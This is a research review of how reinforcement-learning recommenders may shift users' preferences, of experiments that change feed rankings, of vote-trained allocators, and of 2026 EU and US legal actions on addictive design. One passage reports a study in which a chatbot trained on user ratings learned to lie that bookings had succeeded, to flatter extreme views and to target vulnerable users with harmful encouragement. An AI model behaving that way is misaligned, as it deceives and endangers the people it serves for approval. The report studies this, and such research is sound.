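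Krueger and colleagues devised a test in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, and those trained in the ordinary way almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, although each learner still had a discount factor of 0. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra reward when the procedure compared learners, so it copied them.

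Even without this selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice, and Q-learning wrongly credits that benefit to the current action.

Platforms also select among learners. Facebook's notification engineers, for instance, compared the live results of policies with different discount factors. If one policy in a long A/B test happens to make its users easier to engage, its results improve during the test and it is more likely to be selected, even if its training ignored future rewards. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news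 recommender.

### How likely is this on a real platform?

In all of these simulations, the researchers designed the users to be changeable. Krueger and colleagues state that the shift in their news recommender is built in, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which tampering would increase the reward. The experiments therefore show that common algorithms will use such an effect when it is strong enough, but they do not estimate how strong it is in real people.

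The effect would also be much harder to find on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave their system three kinds of post and a large, reliable effect. A platform has millions of posts, and each probably changes a person's tastes very little. An algorithm can't learn from a log that a certain sequence of posts changes people unless an earlier policy happened to show such sequences, and cautious offline methods penalize actions that seldom appear in the log.

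Users' tastes can also drift without any planning by the policy. If a supervised ranker shows people posts that strengthen an interest they already have, they will click on more posts of that kind, and the ranker retrained on those clicks will show them even more. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the far-sighted one, but less strongly. A change in users is therefore not enough to show that a policy has learned to tamper with them.

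A more telling sign would be the pattern in the polarisation experiment, where the policy repeatedly showed people posts they were unlikely to click and later earned more reward as a result. Even this could be ordinary exploration, since a policy that is still learning what someone likes also shows them posts they ignore. Investigators would have to check whether the policy kept doing this after it had learned the user's preferences.

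Deployed systems are already designed to do something close to tampering with users' behaviour, as opposed to their opinions. Facebook's engineers, for instance, wanted a notification policy that could turn inactive users into regular ones. Such a policy earns later reward by changing how people behave. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether those people are glad of the change, which the reward does not measure.

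None of the studies of tastes and opinions by Krueger, Kasirzadeh, Carroll and their co-authors observed a deployed recommender. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. A platform could measure it by randomly assigning users to a myopic or a far-sighted policy for several months, then showing both groups the same feed. Differences in what they chose from it, and in how they felt about their choices, would reveal a lasting effect. An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate that effect, because the two groups see different posts throughout.

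### Language models trained on users' approval

A recommender can influence people only through existing posts, but a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot's reward is a user's thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. Each round of training shifted the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones.

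Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement.

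At first every simulated user gave ratings of this kind, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users. However, the researchers had made the vulnerable users easier to recognise by writing signs of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds.

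Most of these results are not user tampering in the strict sense. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, much as a recommender exploits errors in a reward model. The closest case involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good short-term experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks and make that choice more likely. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

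They also tried two remedies. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data reduced the harm only a little, but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

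## What happens when a platform's objective is changed?

If a platform replaces engagement with another reward, only experiments on real users can show whether the change does any good. Researchers outside the platforms have run several, asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges the feed after the platform has chosen the posts. The extensions use fixed scoring rules rather than reinforcement learning, so the experiments measure how people react to a different selection of posts, but don't show what a learned policy might do to raise the new score.

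### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the strongest of these experiments in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, and randomly assigned each to a control group or to one of five rankers that changed the feeds on all three platforms. The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and spanned a presidential election.

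Two of the rankers only reordered existing content. *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if classifiers detected reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect or shared interests. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved posts and comments down if they contained insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage.

The other three brought in new posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with posts that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

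The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. The researchers measured it with an index that combines warmth ratings from 0 to 100 with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.003 to 0.051). The gap in warmth, about 40 degrees on average, narrowed by 1.5, a change that was not quite statistically significant on its own. Roughly half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

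The table gives the results for each ranker, with the first two measures in standard deviations:

| Ranker | Polarisation index | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
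| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

All five estimates for polarisation are in the same direction, but the differences between rankers could easily be due to chance. "Reported experience" comes from questions about whether, on each platform, people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content that was bad for the world. Reported experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Add News*. Stray and colleagues suggest as possible reasons that news can be depressing, and that people may dislike posts that contradict their views or miss the posts a ranker removed.

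Well-being did not change. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an average effect much larger than 0.04 in either direction. The researchers also found no effect on empathy with the other party, support for political violence, or knowledge of the news, even among people whose ranker added news. Trust in other people rose slightly.

Stray and colleagues conclude that reducing polarisation need not conflict with a business based on engagement, but their evidence is mixed. Across all five rankers, they report that users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. But the paper gives nearly identical figures for the two bridging rankers alone, so these may not be results for all five. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and a gain of only 0.13 on X.

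Participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on desktop Facebook, so the loss there is around 5%, similar to the fall in time spent that Facebook accepted in 2018. Kuaishou counted a 0.13% rise in watch time as a success, and a company with that standard would not consider a 5% loss small. The gain on X is more encouraging, but the researchers do not know why the platforms differ.

### What a browser extension cannot test

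The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. It worked on only the first few dozen posts that the platform supplied, and it reached too few people to affect what creators post. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's research team, argues that because of these limits, a change by the platform itself would have a larger effect. Journalists and politicians might write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people, and people who became less polarised would share less polarising material.

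Creators might also learn to write posts that only look constructive to a classifier. Publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 weights, but not in the way the company had hoped. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because its score depended mostly on the length of a comment. If a platform had rewarded that score, creators could have gained exposure by writing longer comments, and a reinforcement learning policy could have learned to favour long comments even if creators changed nothing.

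About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but those who stayed may not be typical users.

### Why do some experiments find an effect and others none?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of a narrower change on X. For ten days, 1,256 Americans used a browser extension in which a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post expressing at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days,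 then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group.

Warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees in the first group (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) and fell by 2.5 degrees in the second (0.2 to 4.8). Warmth moved in opposite directions when the feed was changed in opposite ways, which makes it more likely that the hostile posts were responsible. In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by about 4. These differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

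Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues report is the gap in warmth towards the two parties, so the two results are not the same measure, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar.

Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in engagement, but their sample was too small to rule out a large one. People who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group. A drop of more than a third would matter to a platform if it were real.

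A 2026 experiment led from Copenhagen studied beliefs about facts and policy rather than feelings about parties. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 liberals and conservatives voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading feeds of three posts. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were expected to improve the group's accuracy.

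Posts approved by the reader's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than posts selected in any other way. Posts approved by both sides increased agreement in some cases, and posts chosen for accuracy improved factual judgements. The experiment shows that the selection rule can matter even when the pool of posts stays the same, but participants read only three posts at a time, which is very different from scrolling through a feed for months.

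Around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshares, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or took away political advertisements. According to Stray and colleagues' summary of the experiments, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

The most likely explanation is that these experiments changed the order or source of posts, while the later ones selected posts by their content. A chronological feed still contains any hostile posts by people's contacts, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources may contain more attacks from the other side. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team favours this explanation, and a 2026 study of X by Gauthier and colleagues supports it. They switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective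 polarisation, so the difference in results cannot be due only to Meta's users being on other platforms.

Part of the answer may also be that any effect in 2020 was too small to notice. Stray and colleagues needed almost 13,000 survey responses to detect a change of 0.027 standard deviations, and three of their five rankers had no significant effect on their own.

The results could also depend on participants' habits. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained a certain amount of politics, and about a third of the posts they saw were political. In the larger experiment, people who had not used X in the weeks beforehand showed about half the average reduction in polarisation, too little to distinguish from zero.

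### Adding a term or setting a limit

The browser experiments changed a feed after the platform's system had produced it. A platform could instead build the new aim into the system's training, most simply by adding a term to the reward, as Facebook did for notification volume and Kuaishou for dislikes and reports. The platform must then measure the new aim for every decision, and someone has to choose the term's weight. Well-being is harder to add than dislikes because platforms don't log it.

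*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that infers users' emotions from their behaviour. An ordinary engagement model chooses the videos until a user's emotion has been negative or neutral for three days in a row. A policy trained by Q-learning then takes over. Its reward is engagement, plus a bonus when the user moves from a negative emotion to a neutral or positive one, plus a smaller bonus for changes in behaviour that a statistical method has identified as causes of better moods.

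The researchers simulated 1,000 users over 30 days, with no real participants, and defined the users' emotions by their patterns of use. Frequent interaction and steady viewing counted as "happy", low engagement as "disappointed", and a lot of scrolling with little watching as "stressed". A policy could therefore make a simulated user "happier" by getting them to interact more, so the term meant to balance engagement is partly another measure of it.

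The reported results also conflict. Jain and colleagues write that the system cut the average number of negative-emotion days from 5.22 to 2.14, with a 2.25% loss of engagement. But their table of variants gives 14.98 negative days for the full system and 15.45 without the emotion bonus, which would be a very small improvement. The study is a worked-out proposal and provides no evidence about how people would feel.

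Adding a term for harm has a further weakness: even when harm is measured well, enough engagement can always outweigh it. Suppose one feed produces 8 units of engagement and 1 of harm, and another produces 14 and 6. If each unit of harm cancels one unit of engagement, the feeds score 7 and 8, and the platform chooses the more harmful one. A hard constraint prevents this. If the platform maximises engagement subject to harm of no more than 2, it can't choose the second feed, however much engagement that feed produces.

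*Diverse Approval* used a rule of this type to select posts. The language model predicted each party's interest on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post needed at least 3 from both. A post with scores of 5 and 2 failed, although its average was higher than a post with two 3s.

To constrain harm, a platform needs a way to measure it and a limit that somebody is willing to defend. The methods that platforms use for budgets would also work for harm, with λ as the weight on each unit of harm. But those methods usually limit an average, which can stay low while a few people suffer badly, as in the chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues. A platform could set separate limits for separate groups, as it can with budgets, if it knew which groups to protect. Kuaishou and Lyft have trained policies under limits on money and coupons, but not on harm to users.

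### Asking users what they want

The platform could also reward the policy for predicted survey answers, as Google did with satisfaction ratings. This requires a steady supply of answers from a representative sample of users. A policy could exploit the prediction errors, which will probably be largest for the kinds of users who never answer surveys.

The choice of question matters at least as much, because each question sets a different objective and the platform still has to choose one. In the Copenhagen experiment, people rated posts approved by their own side as more "insightful", although those posts made their beliefs less accurate. A platform that asked whether posts were insightful would have chosen the feed that misled people most. *Add News* reduced polarisation but made people's reported experience worse, so a platform that asked about experience would have rejected it. In the Twitter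 audit by Milli and colleagues, when readers were asked what they wanted to see, their answers favoured their own political side.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, leave that choice to each user. They start from a psychological theory that sorts human motives into 19 basic values, such as novelty, achievement and caring, and describes which values tend to conflict. A language model labels the values each post expresses. The user sets a weight for each value, and the system orders the posts accordingly.

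In the first experiment, the weights came from a questionnaire that 141 people answered about their values. In the second, 250 people set the weights with controls and watched their own X feed change. Participants then saw the new feed beside X's usual one, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less reliably when they had combined more values. The decline levelled off as the combinations grew more complicated.

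Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of posts in 188 of these feeds with X's order for the same posts. The similarity averaged 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so the order people asked for was almost unrelated to X's.

People's ability to recognise a feed shows that the controls work, but they may still choose values they admire and then dislike the result, or find the feed dull after a week. Individual control also does little for other people affected by what users read, since users can give weight to dominance, one of the 19 values. The same method would let a company or a government set the weights for everybody, a risk that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

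These experiments reranked existing feeds and did not train a policy. A reinforcement learning system could take a user's weights as an input, much as Kuaishou's incentive policy takes the budget price, and receive a reward that differs from user to user. Training would then reward the system for finding posts whose wording earns the right labels, so the labels would have to be harder to game than they needed to be in these experiments.

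### Rewarding a policy for votes

An allocator can also learn from people's votes on its decisions, without anyone defining a good outcome beforehand. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a game about dividing money. One of the four players gets 10 coins every round, and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and an allocator divides it among the players.

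Every simple way to divide the fund has a drawback. If the allocator shares it equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so they do better by keeping their coins and letting others contribute. If everyone gets back their own contribution with interest, nobody has a reason to hold back, but the richest player stays far ahead. The third rule pays players according to the *share* of their coins they contribute. Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything. The fund grows from 16 to 25.6, and each player gets 6.4. The richest player has lost 3.6 coins by cooperating, and in the experiments players in that position held back. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper, gives the same explanation for why unequal starting positions make the allocator's task harder.

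The researchers first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to play and vote as they did. They then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that won the votes of these virtual players. New groups of real people played ten rounds under the learned policy and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money:

| Rival rule | Share of votes for the learned policy |
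|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Own contribution with interest | 60.8% |
| Payment by share of coins contributed | 54.5% |

The learned policy resembled the third rule but gave players almost nothing unless they contributed about half of their coins. It did not beat that rule when the three poorer players had only 2 coins each. In that case it won 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

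A second study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), trained an allocator to sustain a shared resource. The reward was the total that players kept over the whole game and did not depend on votes. The allocator hands out units from a pool that starts at 200 and can never exceed that size. Each of the four players keeps some units and returns the rest, which grow by 40%. If players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

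The study compared the learned policy with three simple rules, using 40 groups of people for each. When the allocator gave all four players equal shares, they were all still receiving units after 40 rounds in only 5% of games. When it gave units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing and could not recover.

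The learned policy gave out more or less depending on the state of the pool. It cut off players who returned little, but soon let them back in. Games lasted to the end 65% of the time, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. Players kept about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and divided it more equally. The researchers then studied the policy and wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. Players preferred the simpler rule, which performed about as well, although the learned policy had the best total.

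In these games, as on a platform, what people receive today affects what they contribute tomorrow. Creators who get no exposure may stop posting, much as players who get no units can return none. Apart from this important similarity, the games are not much like a platform, since four players make one numerical choice per round and see the result in coins. The virtual players in the second study behaved almost exactly like real ones, but tests on Kuaishou's simulated users poorly predicted the size of the gains with real users.

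Voters in the first game had also tried both policies for ten rounds. A platform's users normally experience one policy at a time, and cannot see how it affects other people or how it will affect them in a year. A platform could let people try two feeds in turn before choosing, but they would still vote based only on what they had noticed by then.

A policy trained on votes may also neglect minorities. Koster and colleagues trained another version of their first allocator on virtual players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mostly the three poorer players, who form a majority. Real people preferred the version trained on human behaviour, by 57.2% to 42.8%, because under the other policy the richest player stopped contributing and everyone lost. The majority in the game depended on the contributions of the player it might have exploited. On a social platform,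 however, most users might not notice if a small group of creators disappeared from the feed, so training on votes might not reward a policy for showing them.

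## What do courts and regulators now require?

In 2026 the European Commission (the EU's executive), a California jury and most US states all acted against the ways large platforms keep people using them. The table shows which part of the allocation problem each measure affects.

| Measure | Status | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to assess and reduce risks | In force | Potentially everything, but with no set limit on harm |
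| EU right to a feed without profiling | In force | Data, for users who choose it |
| EU findings on addictive design at TikTok and Meta | Preliminary | Mainly actions, such as autoplay and notifications |
| EU finding on TikTok's For You feed | Preliminary | Data, and possibly the reward |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | New trial refused, companies still contesting it | The cost to a company of negligent design |
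| Meta's settlement with US states | Agreed, subject to court approval | Actions and data, for under-18s |
| New York's rules on feeds and notifications | Due to apply from 25 January 2027 | Data and actions, for under-18s |
| Australia's right to opt out of recommendation algorithms | Proposed | Data, for users who choose it |

### The EU's duty to reduce risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess "systemic risks", which include harm to users' physical and mental well-being. The assessment has to consider how the design of a recommender influences these risks, as *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out. Under Article 35, platforms must reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

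This resembles a hard constraint on harm, but the DSA does not quantify the limit, and platforms make the first assessment themselves. TikTok's 2025 assessment describes "dispersion" models, which avoid showing long runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. According to Isola, the assessment does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company adjusts its tolerance of risk "based on the latest information".

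TikTok rates the risks of online engagement as medium-high before accounting for its safeguards and medium after. Isola objects that the evidence for the lower rating includes removals of videos that broke TikTok's rules, while dispersion deals with videos that break no rule. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of what dispersion achieves, since TikTok could double removals without changing how many videos about sadness a user sees in a row.

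Article 38 of the DSA also requires these platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means analysing data about a person to predict things such as their interests. This limits the data the system can use about the user but does not restrict its reward. A feed without profiling could still show everybody the videos that keep the average viewer watching longest.

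Users also have to choose the non-personalised feed. Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, cites an EU official's figure that 0.2% of TikTok users do so. Most people may prefer a personalised feed, or they may not know they have an alternative.

### Findings on addictive design

In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the DSA, objecting to its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A reward for quick returns, like the one in Kuaishou's retention system, counts frequent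 opening as a success, even though the Commission treats it as a possible warning sign.

The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

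The Commission's findings against Meta on 10 July 2026 were also preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes much the same case and adds that teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. It suggests turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". That phrase concerns the recommender's purpose, which is close to its reward, but it doesn't specify how much less would be enough.

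Meta can now examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. The outcome is uncertain. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the legal basis contestable and the step better understood as strategic and symbolic.

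In early September, 52 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to move faster. A Commission spokesperson replied that Meta and TikTok could still offer commitments but had so far offered nothing that would allow the Commission to close the case (Eunews, 2026).

In another preliminary finding from July, the European Commission considers that TikTok should stop recommending minors' posts to other users through the For You feed, which now recommends some posts by 16- and 17-year-olds. The feed would then give these creators no exposure, however well viewers might respond to their posts.

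### The finding on viewing time

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding on how TikTok's feed chooses videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of content brings more of the same, even when it concerns sadness, isolation or body image. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

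The Commission's finding includes the view that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something, such as pressing "not interested" (Society for Computers & Law, *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*).

The "not interested" button may then have little effect. Suppose a feed gives a video 1 point for every ten seconds of predicted viewing and subtracts the predicted chance that the user will press the button. A video about loneliness, with 40 seconds of predicted viewing and a 20% chance of a press, scores 3.8. A cooking video with 20 seconds and a 2% chance scores 1.98. The cooking video would rank first only if the feed multiplied the chance of a press by more than about 11 before subtracting it.

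The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly and disable viewing time as a recommendation signal. Disabling viewing time comes closest to governing the reward, but its effect depends on what counts as a signal. A recommender can use viewing time as information about past viewing, as a predicted response in the ranking score, and as the reward in training. If TikTok stopped only the first use, it could still train the system to maximise watch time, using likes and comments to predict what holds people's attention.

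A ban that covered training would restrict the reward directly, but would rule out only one component. TikTok could still reward likes, comments or return visits, which may favour some of the same videos. Relying on explicit preferences has drawbacks too, as the audit of Twitter showed.

This finding is not final either. TikTok can propose remedies and may avoid a fine if the Commission accepts them, as it did in an earlier case about advertising transparency. Mediafax reported in November that the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times and had not yet fined it.

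### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Californian case, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube at a young age because of their design. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications.

On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026). It also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million (Good Morning America, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*, 2026).

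The companies deny wrongdoing. They point to their parental controls and screen-time tools, and argue that many things besides design influence how people behave online. They also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected that defence in June and refused a new trial. She reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that the court had repeatedly instructed jurors not to consider content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Google, which owns YouTube, said it planned to appeal. Meta said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling, and argued that the plaintiff's theory is also an attempt to get around the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

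The distinction between design and content could make a reward difficult to challenge in court. Lawyers can criticise endless scrolling or night-time notifications without discussing any particular post. But a recommender's reward affects people largely by determining which posts they see, so it would be harder to show that it harmed someone without relying on the content of those posts.

The damages are tiny for companies of this size, and paying them does not require either company to change its algorithms. But Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports more than 3,300 addiction-related cases pending in California's state courts against Meta, Google, Snap and ByteDance, and another 2,400 lawsuits in federal court. If every state case ended in a $6 million award, which is unlikely, the total would be about $20 billion. A risk of that size gives managers a reason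 to reduce harm, but it will affect a learned policy only if they change the policy's reward or constraints.

### Limits on what minors receive

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed addictive features and hidden their risks to children. The deal needs court approval, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If the payments were spread evenly, each year's would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and making a matching payment.

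Meta denies the allegations but has agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. According to WPSU's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026), the changes include:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only parents can lift
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- a default block on notifications overnight, and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year
- the option of a feed that is not personalised
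- no display of how many likes a minor's posts receive.

DT Next's *Here’s What Is Changing for Teens on Instagram and Facebook* describes on-screen prompts after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of use and an option to turn off autoplay.

The block on notifications removes SEND from the policy's options for part of the day. If "overnight" also means midnight to 6 a.m., the block covers 13 hours of a school day. A policy rewarded for visits would still learn the most effective times to send in the other 11 hours, and might send a batch of notifications at 3 p.m.

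The time limit affects return more strongly. Once a teenager has used up the two hours, the policy cannot increase their watch time that day. Encouraging the heaviest users therefore adds less to return, but encouraging those well below the limit adds as much as before. An independent auditor will assess how well the safety features work. WPSU and DT Next list no changes to what Meta's algorithms maximise.

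The settlement lets teenagers switch off personalisation, whereas New York's rules turn it off by default. Under the state's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024, a platform needs a parent's consent to give anyone under 18 a feed ranked using data about that user, or to send them notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow, for example in chronological order. Because the restrictions apply by default, they should affect many more people than an opt-out would, provided that platforms can tell who is under 18.

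Australia's proposal would give users a right to opt out of recommendation algorithms. Few TikTok users in the EU have chosen the app's feed without profiling, and if Australians opted out at a similar rate, the proposal would change little for most users.

### Is heavy use addiction?

Platforms also argue that heavy use is not addiction. A person may spend hours on an app because they enjoy it or because their friends are there, while addiction implies some loss of control. The American field experiment on digital addiction partly supports this argument, since it attributed less than a third of use to self-control problems.

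Some of the evidence against the platforms also does not make this distinction clearly. The hours a teenager spends online at night do not show whether the teenager wanted to stop. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who was due to testify in the states' case, told WPSU that about half of children report at least one symptom of clinical dependency on social media, but one symptom is not enough for a diagnosis.

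The DSA requires platforms to reduce risks to well-being, and the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence harmed one person. Neither the law nor the verdict depends on most heavy users being addicted, because a company can be careless about a minority of users even if the majority enjoy all the time they spend on the platform.

The platforms' argument is stronger against some of the remedies. A two-hour limit treats a teenager who cannot stop scrolling the same as one who is talking to friends. A reward based on whether users thought their time was well spent could distinguish between them, but none of these measures specifically requires a platform to ask users that.
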